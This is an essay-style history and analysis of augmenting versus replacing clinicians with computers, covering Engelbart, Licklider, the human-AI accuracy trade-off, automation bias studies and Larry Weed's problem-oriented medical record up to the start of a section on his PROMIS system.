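# Augmenting or replacing clinicians: Larry Weed, Douglas Engelbart and the evidence on dividing medical work between people and computers

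## What it means to augment a clinician rather than replace one

Since the 1960s, designers of medical computer systems have pursued two aims. The first, usually called intelligence augmentation (IA), is to extend what clinicians and patients can do. A program might pull together a scattered record or remind a doctor of a disease that fits the symptoms, and a person then makes the judgement. The second aim is to have the program make the judgement, so that it names the disease or picks the treatment and care proceeds on its answer. The most extreme form of this is autonomous AI, whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first.

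Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, worked out the idea of augmentation in the most detail. His classic statement of it was a 1962 report for the US Air Force that was not about medicine. Larry Weed, the American physician who reorganised the patient's chart around a numbered list of problems, came to similar questions through his work on hospital wards. His approach doesn't fit neatly into either augmentation or replacement, because he wanted software to take recall and matching away from doctors and wanted patients to make the decisions. The term has since spread, and the American Medical Association now prefers to read "AI" as "augmented intelligence".

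### Engelbart's framework

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined his subject as increasing a person's capability "to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it well enough for the purpose at hand, and to work out solutions. The gains he listed were faster or better understanding, a useful grasp of something that had been too complex to grasp, quicker or better solutions, and solutions to problems that had looked insoluble. The professions he had in mind included diplomats, attorneys, life scientists and designers. He did not list physicians, but nothing in his definition excludes them.

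That definition includes understanding as well as solutions. A program that reads scans correctly but gives no reasons helps its user reach better solutions without understanding the patient any better. Engelbart described the gains as a mixture, so he might have accepted such a program as one component, but he had little interest in what he called "isolated clever tricks". He wanted a whole way of working that combined hunches and a feel for the situation with formal notation and electronic aids.

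Engelbart illustrated this by imagining an architect at a screen three feet on a side, controlled by a computer he called the architect's "clerk". The architect is designing a building on a steep hillside. He points at two spots, and the clerk displays the distance and the difference in height between them. He types in a six-inch slab floor and twelve-inch walls, and the structure appears on the screen. He adjusts it, asks for something from a handbook, and adjusts it again. The clerk works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It runs through the daily movements of the future occupants and marks where they will get in each other's way. The architect's working lists grow into a linked structure that records the thinking behind the design. He can pass the whole file to a builder or the client, who can explore it and attach notes.

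The clerk draws, measures, looks things up and finds faults that the architect would probably have missed. The architect proposes every design on the screen and decides what to do about the glare.

Engelbart, however, attributed the improvement to more than the computer. He argued that people extend their inborn abilities by four means: artifacts, the physical objects they use to handle things and symbols; language, the concepts they use to divide up the world and the symbols for those concepts; methodology, their procedures and strategies; and training, which makes the other three usable. *Augmenting Human Intellect* calls a person combined with these means the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. On this view, nobody in a modern society works unaided. A doctor with no computer in the room still relies on disease names, a stethoscope,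 a set order for taking a history and years of residency.

A new tool therefore matters only through its effect on the rest of the system. Engelbart used the example of writing a memo. The writer plans, develops the subject matter, composes, produces a copy and distributes it, and an "executive capability" decides which of these processes to call on and when. If the writer gets a machine that automatically retypes lines of an old draft when a stylus is swept over them, copying becomes faster. The writer can also put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, which changes planning and makes more complicated arguments manageable. Engelbart thought a single innovation like this could force a person to redesign much of how they work. By the same reasoning, it is risky to install software in a clinic and leave training and routines as they were.

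Engelbart's one experiment made people worse at handling symbols, because making them better was hard to test in 1962. His group tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to typing and to writing with an ordinary pencil. The brick-pencil was slower and less precise. Writers who hurried had to write larger, and copying the passage out twice tired an untrained arm. Engelbart then asked what would have happened to a civilisation that had no better pencil. He supposed that its records would have taken a different form, and that few people would have bothered to write out long calculations or carefully reasoned arguments. From this he developed the hypothesis that the means people have for manipulating symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work.

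The experiment supports only the first link of that chain. It shows that a clumsy instrument slows writing, which few would have doubted, but the step from there to the quality of thought is an inference. Engelbart called the framework rudimentary, and when he republished it as a book chapter, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), he asked readers to regard it as tentative. He also proposed trying the approach first on computer programmers, whose work he could watch closely. The 1962 report therefore supplies a definition and a way of looking at tools, but evidence that augmented professionals do better had to come later, from other people.

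### Amplifiers and partners

During the study, people joked that Engelbart was trying to build an "intelligence amplifier". He disliked the phrase at first because he wanted to match people's existing intelligence better to their problems, not to make them cleverer. He later accepted it on the understanding that the whole H-LAM/T system becomes more intelligent while the person's native intelligence stays the same.

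The phrase came from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) starts from the observation that nobody scores above 200 on IQ tests, while society's problems have no similar limit. Ashby proposed treating problem solving as selecting the right item from a set of possibilities. He argued that selection can be done in two stages, with a small first selection leading to a much larger second one. In his example, he needs a plumber and chooses Green from the two he knows, a selection of one bit of information. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

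A machine could do the secretary's job. Ashby imagined people specifying the society they wanted, such as one with fewer than 100,000 unemployed and no more than ten violent crimes a week. A machine would then search possible arrangements until it found one that met those conditions, without further input from its designer. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) ends with the same idea, that if intellectual power is the power of appropriate selection, people can amplify it much as they amplify physical power.

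Ashby's amplifier and Engelbart's clerk are quite different machines. In Ashby's, the human sets the goal and the device chooses the answer. A medical version would let a doctor specify a blood pressure, then try drugs until the patient reached it. Most people would now say this replaces the doctor's judgement, although Ashby thought of his design as amplification. Calling a machine an amplifier therefore tells us little unless we also know what the person still does.

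In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider answered that question more explicitly than either of the others. He expected people and computers to work in a partnership as close as that between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations, which together are too common to ignore. Computers would do the routine work between decisions, such as converting hypotheses into models, testing the models against data, plotting, calculating and retrieving information. Licklider also gave computers some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a clearly secondary role.

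His evidence was his own attempt to record how he spent his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours calculating to put the results into comparable form, then saw the answer in seconds. He admitted that one subject was a poor sample, but a doctor hunting through a chart for an old test result is doing the same kind of preparatory work.

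Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and he presented the partnership between people and computers as a long interim that might last ten years or five hundred. He also described systems he did not count as partnerships, in which designers had tried and failed to automate everything and had kept human operators for the remaining work. He wrote that the people in those systems are there more to help than to be helped.

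### Four steps of clinical work

In Licklider's partnership, the computer completely replaces people in plotting and calculating but augments them in the work as a whole. A clear discussion of medicine therefore has to break the work into parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who study how people work with automated systems, separated four classes of function that designers can automate independently and to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In a clinic these become gathering data, listing options, deciding and acting. (The second match is a little loose, since analysis covers more than listing possible diagnoses or treatments.) The division of labour in any clinical system can then be described by whether the clinician, the patient or the computer does each step.

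Some invented examples show how software can help with a step or take it over.

| Step | The software helps | The software takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | A screen reminds the nurse to ask about allergies | The patient answers a program's questions and no clinician takes a history |
| List options | A program adds possible causes to the doctor's own list | The doctor works only from the program's list |
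| Decide | The doctor picks a drug and a program warns of an interaction | The program's diagnosis stands without review |
| Act | A pump displays a suggested dose and the nurse sets it | The pump changes the dose by itself |

*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026) applies the four functions to checking a patient's medicines on admission to hospital. Somebody has to list what the patient actually takes, find where the list differs from the hospital's orders, decide what to do about each difference, and then update the record and tell the patient. A hospital could hand the first two steps entirely to software and leave the third to a pharmacist, who would lose two tasks and may well become better at deciding what to do about the differences.

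But the steps affect one another. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it, and that it can create new demands for coordination. In medicine, the clearest example is a program's list of suggested diagnoses. A doctor who chooses freely from five suggestions still makes the decision, but may never consider a sixth diagnosis that the program left out.

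The phrase "human in the loop" belongs to the third and fourth steps. It means that a person must review or approve the system's output before it takes effect. Arrangements that sound similar can differ a good deal, as shown by a scale that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris drew up in 1995 and that MITRE, an American research organisation, quotes in a discussion of aviation. The scale starts with unaided work, followed by "decision support", where the system suggests and the person decides and acts. At the next level the system decides and acts if the person agrees, then at the one above it decides and acts unless the person vetoes it, and the last level is full automation. Agreement and veto are easy to confuse, but they have different results when the clinician is busy. A system that requires agreement does nothing until somebody looks, while one that only allows a veto goes ahead.

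Clinicians do not always know which arrangement they are in. In the *ROECSG report* (2026), a survey of radiation oncology, 41 of the 68 respondents who used AI said it automated tasks without affecting clinical judgement, 16 said it informed their management of patients, and three said it drove decisions. The other eight were unsure what part it played, though these numbers are small. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a related difficulty in European regulation. The rules use the maker's intended purpose to separate software that informs a decision from software that drives one, but the software's actual influence depends on how people behave when using it.

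### When an assisted clinician beats the AI alone

Behaviour in front of the screen can be put into a short formula. Studies in this field compare up to three arrangements: the clinician alone, the assisted clinician, who sees the AI's answer and then decides, and the AI alone. Suppose the AI is right in a fraction *p* of cases. When it is right, the doctor keeps the correct answer with probability *a*. When it is wrong, the doctor corrects it with probability *r*. The pair is then right in a share of cases equal to

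*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

In a hypothetical example, an AI is right 90% of the time, and the clinician using it keeps 95% of its correct answers (*a* = 0.95) and corrects 40% of its wrong ones (*r* = 0.4). Together they are right 85.5% + 4%, or 89.5%, of the time, which is slightly worse than the AI alone. If *a* rises to 0.97, they are right 91.3% of the time, which is better than the AI alone.

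In 1,000 patients, the AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The first doctor corrects 40 of the 100 errors but wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct answers, for a net loss of five. The second doctor also corrects 40 errors but wrongly overrides only 27 correct answers, for a net gain of 13. The pair is more accurate than the AI alone when the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce, or when (1 − *p*) × *r* is greater than *p* × (1 − *a*). At 90% AI accuracy, raising *a* by one percentage point helps as much as raising *r* by nine, because the AI gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

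As the AI improves, the condition gets harder to meet. The next table keeps the same two doctors and changes only the machine.

| AI alone | With a doctor at *a* = 0.95, *r* = 0.4 | With a doctor at *a* = 0.97, *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 91.3% |
| 95% | 92.3% | 94.2% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 96.4% |

The first doctor stops adding accuracy once the AI's own accuracy passes about 89%, and the second once it passes about 93%, though neither doctor has become less competent. A doctor who would have scored 75% alone still gains a lot from the 99% accurate AI, so "AI helps doctors" and "doctors make the AI worse" can both be true of the same data.

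Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a more general version of this condition and examined seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. In three of the seven, the pair did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. In one of those three, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions. The published counts give an *a* of about 0.945 and an *r* of about 0.42, close to the illustrative doctor above. The pair was right 80% of the time, against 73% for the AI and 77% for the endoscopists. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, endoscopists with the same *a* and *r* would have been right about 89% of the time with its help, slightly less often than the AI alone.

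The clinicians alone had been slightly more accurate than the AI in all three successes and less accurate in all four failures. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI weakens people's habit of correcting it. That may happen, but it doesn't seem to explain their own results for knee scans. There the radiologists reached the right answer in about two-thirds of the cases where the AI was wrong, so they were hardly deferring to it. The radiologists working with the AI scored 77%, against 80% for the AI alone, because they also gave a wrong final answer in a fifth of the cases where the AI was right, usually by sticking to a mistake of their own.

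Larger collections of experiments, most of them outside medicine, show the same average result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Results on both comparisons tended to be better when the person and the AI did different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too, but it is what one would expect if the choice between augmenting and replacing has to be made for each step.

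### What moves the two probabilities

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice when it is wrong, and it appears in the formula as a low *r*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for it in the summer of 2025 in 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and question its output. Each physician worked through six vignettes (written patient cases) and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model (an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language). For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. They named the correct diagnosis first in 76% of cases, against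 90% for the others.

So training did not protect them. It is harder to tell how much of the gap is bias, because the physicians who received bad advice were misled in some cases and, in those same cases, also lacked the good advice that helped their colleagues. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects, but the trial had none.

The opposite fault, ignoring advice that is right, lowers *a*. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that it did more harm than following wrong advice. They used ten datasets covering more than 41,000 human decisions, four of them on skin lesions or colonoscopy and the rest on matters such as fake videos and hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Because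 the AI was right in 77% of cases overall, people lost more correct answers by rejecting its good advice than they kept by rejecting its bad advice.

These results cast doubt on the usual remedy of telling doctors to be more sceptical of the machine. That should raise *r*, but unless doctors can tell good advice from bad it will also lower *a*, and with an accurate AI the loss outweighs the gain. Berger and colleagues instead simulated a different procedure on the same ten datasets. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This beat the advice arrangement by about 4.5 percentage points, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and it let through more of the AI's mistakes than advised people did.

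Deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability after relying on a tool, acts more slowly. Berger and colleagues describe the risk as a paradox in which giving the human the final say on a machine's advice can wear down the ability to judge that advice well. The illustrative doctor with *a* = 0.97 improves on a 90% accurate machine only while *r* stays above 0.27. If years of agreeing with the machine bring *r* down from 0.4 to 0.25, the pair's accuracy falls to 89.8%, slightly worse than the machine alone. A trial that lasts an afternoon cannot detect this decline because it measures *r* only on that day.

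The formula counts every error equally, although a missed cancer and a needless biopsy are very different mistakes. It also leaves out reasons other than accuracy for keeping a person involved, chiefly that a court or a patient can hold a doctor to account. And it covers only what happens after the first of the four steps. An AI's 90% accuracy on written cases applies to cases in which somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and put the findings in order. On an ordinary ward in the 1960s, much of that information was missing from the chart or scattered through it.

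## Weed's problem-oriented medical record

Lawrence Weed (1923–2017) qualified as a doctor at Columbia University in 1947 and then spent years doing laboratory research on the chemistry of nucleic acids. In the 1950s he was a professor of medicine and pharmacology at Yale, where he also went onto the wards with students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Wise (2024) reports in *For Whom the Note Scrolls* that Weed found their notes "chaotic" and thought the disorder harmed the residents' thinking, their training and the care of their patients.

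Weed thought doctors should record their work as promptly as laboratory technicians. In a 1971 lecture at Emory University, transcribed in HIStalk's *Larry Weed Internal Medicine Grand Rounds Transcript* (2022), he said he would fire a technician who read an instrument on Wednesday and wrote the numbers down on Thursday. Doctors, he said, wrote discharge summaries three weeks late, and some wrote all their progress notes on Sunday morning.

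He left Yale to set up a new programme in Maine and then ran an outpatient clinic in Cleveland, where, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Larry Weed* (2017), he refined his alternative. He called it the problem-oriented medical record, or POMR. He published a first account in 1964, a fuller one in 1968 as "Medical records that guide and teach" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a book in 1969.

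### Charts filed by source

Hospitals at the time filed a patient's papers by source, with laboratory slips, X-ray reports and nurses' notes in separate groups. This suited the people who produced the papers, since a laboratory could add its slip without knowing anything else about the patient. Weed called this the source-oriented record and thought it nearly useless to anyone trying to understand the patient.

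At Emory he demonstrated this on a chart he had picked from the clinic that morning. An early sheet listed the woman's problem as probable phenobarbital addiction, and a doctor's workup listed a stroke and severe anxiety. Weed also found a urinary infection, chronic lung disease, X-rays of her hip, shoulder and hand, and blood tests that neither a stroke nor anxiety would explain. He thought she had at least ten problems and feared he had missed some. The order sheet didn't help, because a doctor who writes "penicillin" without a reason could be treating the urinary tract, the lungs or an ear.

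Weed worried about safety as well as tidiness. In one of his examples, a patient takes guanethidine for high blood pressure and amitriptyline for depression. Amitriptyline weakens the effect of guanethidine. If one doctor stops the amitriptyline and another raises the guanethidine, the patient may go into shock, fall and injure her head. Each decision can look reasonable to a doctor who knows about only one of the two illnesses.

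### The four parts

Weed's record begins with a data base, a fixed set of information that staff collect from every patient before reasoning about the case. Froom (1977), in *A Decade of Problem-Oriented Medical Records*, lists the six items in the original proposal: the present complaint, a mainly social profile of the patient, current illnesses, past history with a review of the body's systems, a physical examination and laboratory findings. Weed argued that the set should be fixed in advance because nobody can list a problem without having looked for it. Some interns asked five questions about allergies and others 55, so the problems found in a patient depended on who was on duty. He admitted that any fixed set was arbitrary, but compared it to the length of a football field, which is also arbitrary but has to be fixed for anyone to tell whether a player has scored. He allowed a much shorter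 version for a nail in the foot.

Weed thought non-physicians could collect patient data. In his clinic he trained nurses to do pelvic, breast and thyroid examinations, and he said they found much more than the doctors had. He also had non-physicians take the vital signs and go through a 32-item questionnaire, which took nine to 11 minutes, and he reported that the doctors had been missing an average of 5.2 problems per patient. That figure is rough, because he did not explain in the lecture how he counted a missed problem, and any systematic search will find things that a hurried one misses.

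The doctor uses the data base to write a numbered, dated problem list, which is kept up to date at the front of the chart. A problem is anything that needs management or diagnostic investigation, and Weed included social difficulties. The strictest rule is that doctors must state each problem at the level they understand it. A doctor who suspects rheumatic heart disease but is sure only of heart failure writes "heart failure", and one who is not even sure of that writes "shortness of breath".

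Weed illustrated this with a new intern who had written "organic heart disease" with a question mark. The intern had seen a strange electrocardiogram and was embarrassed to say so. Weed told him to write down the strange electrocardiogram, then asked what was strange about it, and they arrived at "U waves", a bump in the tracing. Any colleague who heard that over the telephone at night would know to check the patient's potassium.

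Weed banned suspected diagnoses from the problem list for the same reason. Suppose a resident enters "rule out diabetes" for a woman with vaginitis, and her glucose test comes back normal. The resident considers the matter closed and sends her home, although she still has the vaginitis that prompted the test.

Suspected diagnoses belong in the plans, which the doctor writes separately for each problem. A plan covers what further information to get, how to treat the problem and what to tell the patient. Weed thought that nobody should be able to write an order without attaching it to a problem.

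Progress notes follow the same numbering. For each problem the doctor writes a SOAP note, whose letters stand for subjective (how the patient feels), objective (examination findings and test results), assessment (what the doctor makes of them) and plan (what to do next). Weed particularly disliked the note "doing well". A cardiologist who writes it about a woman with heart failure, glaucoma and a broken hip usually means that her heart is fine.

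### One patient, two charts

Take an invented patient, a woman of 61 who comes into hospital in 1970 because her diabetes is out of control. She also has high blood pressure. After six days, a source-filed chart might contain this:

| Part of the chart | Entries |
|---|---|
| Doctors' notes | Day 1: tired for two months, right knee sore. Impression: diabetes, hypertension. Day 6: doing well, home tomorrow |
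| Nurses' notes | Blood pressure 185/105 on day 1, 150/90 on day 5. Day 3: patient reports dark stools. Day 5: breathless on the stairs |
| Order sheet | Insulin, chlorothiazide, aspirin |
| Laboratory sheets | Glucose 310 on day 1, 160 on day 5. Haemoglobin 9.4 on day 1, 9.0 on day 5 |

Every entry is correct and in its proper place. Her haemoglobin is 9.4 and falling, well below the normal minimum of about 12 for a woman. Dark stools can mean bleeding in the stomach or bowel, which aspirin can cause. But a doctor, a nurse and a laboratory technician have each recorded part of this on different pages, and the doctor planning her discharge has put her tiredness down to diabetes and sees no reason to look further.

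Here are the same facts in Weed's form:

| Problem | Findings | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diabetes | Glucose 310, now 160 | Insulin |
| 2. High blood pressure | 185/105, now 150/90 | Chlorothiazide |
| 3. Anaemia, cause unknown | Haemoglobin 9.4, then 9.0; tired, breathless, dark stools | |
| 4. Sore right knee | Sore on admission | Aspirin |

The third problem has no plan. Nobody needs to know much medicine to notice the blank, and a nurse or a student could ask about it. The rule about orders has also brought out the sore knee as a problem, since the aspirin had to belong to something. A doctor who now turns to the anaemia might write:

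- Subjective: tired for two months, dark stools since day 3.
- Objective: haemoglobin 9.4, then 9.0; breathless on the stairs.
- Assessment: cause unknown. She may be bleeding from the stomach or bowel, possibly because of the aspirin.
- Plan: test the stools for blood and measure iron; stop the aspirin; explain this to her and put off the discharge.

But the blank appears only if somebody copies the low haemoglobin from the laboratory sheet to the problem list. Otherwise the list has three entries, each with a plan, and the chart looks complete. This is why Weed said he wanted hospitals to be "ruthless" with doctors who let the list fall out of date. He did not blame doctors for choosing the wrong treatment for heart failure, because the right choice was often unclear.

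### Augmentation on paper

None of this involved a computer. In Engelbart's terms, Weed changed the language (a "problem" instead of an "impression"), the method and the sheets of paper, and he wanted medical schools to supply the training. The doctor still decides what the problems are, what they mean and what to do about them, but the new layout of the facts makes those decisions easier to get right. Weed said of medical data that "the way you handle it determines the way you think", which is close to Engelbart's hypothesis about the tools people use for handling symbols. Like Engelbart, he supported his claim mainly with examples.

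Weed argued that doctors had behaved as oracles who know the answers, when they should act as guidance systems that take a step, look at the result and correct the course. This approach suits long illnesses better than short ones. The Health Care Blog's *The Problem-Oriented Medical Record* (2013), a commentary on a later book by Weed and his son Lincoln, makes the same point about chronic disease, in which treatment often consists of several measures that need adjusting over the years. A doctor who works this way depends less on memory and more on the record. Weed later made his full case against relying on memory and presented software to replace it.

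Weed also wanted the record open to audit. He compared a surgeon's reputation to a golf score recalled three years later without a scorecard, which always comes out better than it was. To judge a surgeon, a reviewer needs to know how many operations there were and how many patients got infections or died, and to judge an ordinary ward, which problem each drug was for. Weed argued that a hospital that can't check the quality of its care has no way to produce good care. He expected nurses to benefit too, because a nurse who knows why she is giving penicillin can notice when two doctors treat the same infection differently.

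Patients could also read the record. In 1975 Weed published a book for the public, *Your Health Care and How to Manage It*, and e-Patient Dave (2017), in *Larry Weed, 1975*, quotes from it: "The patient must have a copy of his own record". Wise writes that Weed's writings never directly mention patients using their own records, which may be true of his 1960s articles but not of his later work. A patient who can see the problem list can point out what is missing, and in the invented case the woman knew about the dark stools.

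### A quick success

Weed's ideas spread fast. Within five years of the method's introduction, more than 250 articles, books and letters had discussed it, and Froom, a family physician in Rochester, New York, counted only two notable dissents among them. The Veterans Administration required its hospitals to use it. Most US medical schools were teaching some form of it within about five years of the *New England Journal* paper. *Problem-oriented documentation* (Altman, Lin and Earnest, 2023) gives the share as 73% by 1973, and Froom gives 82% by 1972, though both rely on the same 1974 article.

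Hospitals adopted the method more slowly. In a 1973 American Hospital Association survey, 15% of hospitals had at least one department that used it fully and 26% had adopted it in part. The association put off publishing the results because practice varied so much. Even enthusiasts altered the design. *The Problem Oriented Medical Record* (Froom, 1974) describes leaving short-lived illnesses off the problem list and writing medicines on the back of it. Such changes are sensible in family practice, but they make it harder to say exactly what spread.

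Froom also pointed out that the schools had adopted the new record before anyone showed it was better than the old one. He called this extraordinary, although he liked the method.

### The critics of 1973

Both dissents appeared in 1973. Feinstein (1973) opposed the system in *The Problems of the "Problem-Oriented Medical Record"*, while Stephen Goldfinger called his article "a critique from a believer". According to Froom, they complained that the system gave too much attention to style, repeated the same data under several problems, took time from patients and lacked a standard vocabulary for problems. They also objected that it considers each problem apart from the whole patient.

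This last complaint, usually called fragmentation, was common among doctors at the time. In the case of the invented patient, a doctor working through the list one problem at a time may prescribe chlorothiazide, which lowers blood pressure but can raise blood sugar, under problem 2. A few days later, the doctor may raise the insulin under problem 1 without connecting the two. Weed answered that after taking each problem in depth, the doctor must go back to the complete list and consider the problems together. Having the list on one page makes that easier, but the form doesn't require it, which is a real gap in the design. *Determinants of a successful problem list* (Simons, Cillessen and Hazelzet, 2016) reviewed 38 recent articles and found a recurring recommendation that software should let doctors link related problems and attach one note to several of them.

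Goldfinger's deeper objection was that an orderly record does not make care good. Schwartz and Schreiner's *Remembering the Classics* reprints his main points. He argued that no reviewer can be sure a record contains the ambiguous remarks a patient made or the puzzling finding the doctor would rather forget, so an audit of the record can never be an audit of the care. He proposed writing "C.J.", for clinical judgement, beside every arrow in Weed's diagram.

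J. Willis Hurst, an Emory cardiologist and one of Weed's strongest supporters, replied with two colleagues that the record is like a car, which people can build badly, leave in the garage or drive recklessly. A car is meant to get somewhere, and the record is meant to help find and correct deficiencies in care. Hurst and his colleagues thereby conceded much of what Goldfinger said. An auditor can see from the record that the woman's anaemia has no plan, but not that nobody asked about her stools.

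Weed had little patience with the complaint that lists and numbers interfere with the art of medicine. He said that Bach wrote three beats to the bar without feeling cramped. That answers doctors who dislike rules, but not Goldfinger, who argued that the rules leave out the judgement needed to apply them. Takeda's *What has Changed after Dr. Lawrence Weed's paper in 1968?* quotes Weed as saying, "Lack of time is never a legitimate argument against keeping data in order." He advised hurried doctors to choose one problem and handle it very well, and he wanted other staff to take over much of the data collection. Doctors with neither the staff nor the time might reasonably have found this unhelpful.

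### What the comparisons found

By 1977 Froom had found only two studies that compared the problem-oriented record with the older format. In one of them, Fletcher (1974), readers audited matched records in both formats by answering ten factual questions about them. They were no faster and no more accurate with the problem-oriented version. Froom noted that the researchers had derived the test records from real ones, so the test records may have been unrepresentative.

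Fletcher's result counts against Weed's claim that auditors can barely use a source-filed chart, but it has less to do with his claim about omissions. Someone who wanted the invented patient's haemoglobin on day 1 could look it up on a laboratory sheet, but the problem in her case was that nobody thought to ask for it.

Switz (1976) came closer to testing this. He compared how doctors in one hospital identified, described and treated anaemia during the year before the change to problem-oriented records and four months after it, and found no appreciable difference. Supporters replied that the hospital had not yet defined its data base and that the two groups of patients came from different periods. Both criticisms are fair. But four months is long enough for most staff to learn a new form, and if the method helps only when a hospital carries out every part of it under close supervision, many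 hospitals will not benefit.

Even willing doctors found it hard to keep records this way. In *Improving Problem Oriented Medical Records Through Self-Audit* (Dickie and Bass, 1980), doctors at a family medicine teaching centre in Ontario used a standard form to check their own charts. Three weeks later, their records had improved significantly compared with a control group's, especially in recording prescriptions and linking progress notes to the problem list. But only half of the charts had notes linked to the list.

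The evidence for the problem list on its own is more favourable. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* describes two studies. Simborg and colleagues tracked patients over consecutive visits to six clinics and found that practitioners were more likely to follow up a diagnosed problem if they had put it on the list. Hartung and colleagues found that, among patients whose hearts were known to pump weakly, those with "heart failure" on their problem list were more likely to receive the appropriate drugs.

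An entry could have this effect by reminding the next doctor. But a doctor who takes a condition seriously may be more likely both to list it and to treat it, in which case the entry is only a sign of the doctor's concern. Separating these explanations would require a trial that added the entry for randomly chosen patients. Like the comparisons of the 1970s, these studies used process measures, which record whether somebody took the right step, rather than patients' health outcomes.

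### Problem lists in electronic records

The problem list moved into software and then into American regulation. According to *Clinician attitudes toward and use of electronic problem lists*, certified electronic records had to let doctors create a coded problem list. The federal "meaningful use" rules, which paid doctors to adopt electronic records, required them to enter at least one coded problem, or a statement that there were none, for at least 80% of their patients. A doctor could meet that target with one entry per patient. Weed wanted the list to be complete and current, which is far harder for a regulator to check.

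Many problem lists fall well short of Weed's standard. In *Automation of a problem list using natural language processing*, researchers at Intermountain Health Care in Utah described their handwritten hospital problem lists as usually incomplete and inaccurate, and often unused. Simons and colleagues found that clinicians disagree about what belongs on a list and who should maintain it. Even a list that doctors read can direct their attention to the wrong thing. Mark Schreiner, a physician, describes having a benign thyroid nodule removed in 2003, in which the laboratory found tiny cancers that never needed treatment. For years the first entry on his problem list was "history of thyroid cancer", and many of his doctors began the visit by asking about it.

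Notes also grew longer. Writing for KevinMD (2017) after Weed's death, a physician who learned the SOAP format in 1973 remembered the early notes as more informative than current ones, and blamed electronic records and the billing rules of Medicare, the US public insurer. Since January 2021, those rules have no longer required doctors to record a set number of examination findings to justify a visit's price. The price now depends on the complexity of the problems they dealt with, which is closer to what Weed wanted in a note.

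At UCHealth, a hospital group in Colorado, Altman and colleagues suspected that doctors avoided problem-oriented notes because the software made them awkward to write. The tool that came with their electronic record required several clicks to open each diagnosis, and primary care doctors used it for fewer than 10% of their visit plans. One physician who could program spent about 80 hours building a replacement. It shows the visit's diagnoses in one column, the previous and current plans for the selected diagnosis in a second, and the relevant drugs, test results and orders in a third. By April 2022, after trainers had promoted it across the group, 894 clinicians were voluntarily using it in 28% of all outpatient visits and 55% of primary care visits. Altman and colleagues did not measure whether the tool changed care.

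That third column automates what Weed's residents had to do by copying. Dunea (2015), editor of the medical history journal *Hektoen International*, called the original system well intentioned but "complex and impractical", and it often was when kept on paper. Takeda writes that Weed thought a manual method would fail and that the record needed a computer. By the time Froom was asking for better evidence in 1977, Weed's group was already building a computerized version called PROMIS.

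## PROMIS, the computerised record that guided each step of care

Weed's group at the University of Vermont began work on PROMIS, the Problem-Oriented Medical Information System, in 1967. *Policy Implications of Medical Information Systems* (1977), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the system in detail from the years when it was running. It lists three problems that the group wanted to solve: doctors depended on memory, records organised large amounts of data badly, and doctors got little useful feedback on whether their care had been appropriate. Putting the four parts of Weed's record on a computer would help organise the data, but to reduce doctors' dependence on memory, the group also had to put medical knowledge into the computer.

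From 1971 to 1975, PROMIS ran on a 20-bed gynaecology ward in the university's teaching hospital in Burlington. Two large computers drove 14 touch-screen terminals. The group connected the radiology department, the clinical laboratory, the pharmacy and the lounge where surgeons wrote up their operations. Ward secretaries relayed messages to departments without a connection, and the hospital kept paper charts because only one service used the computer. The group then rebuilt PROMIS for smaller, cheaper machines and installed it on an internal medicine floor at the end of 1976. By then the project had received about $4 million from the federal National Center for Health Services Research, plus money from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the medical school. By comparison, the Technicon Corporation and its predecessor had spent over $25 million on a commercial hospital system.

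### A physician at the screen

Staff used PROMIS through "frames", each a screenful of text with a list of choices, usually no more than half a dozen. When the user touched a choice, another frame replaced the current one. By 1977 PROMIS had over 33,000 frames.

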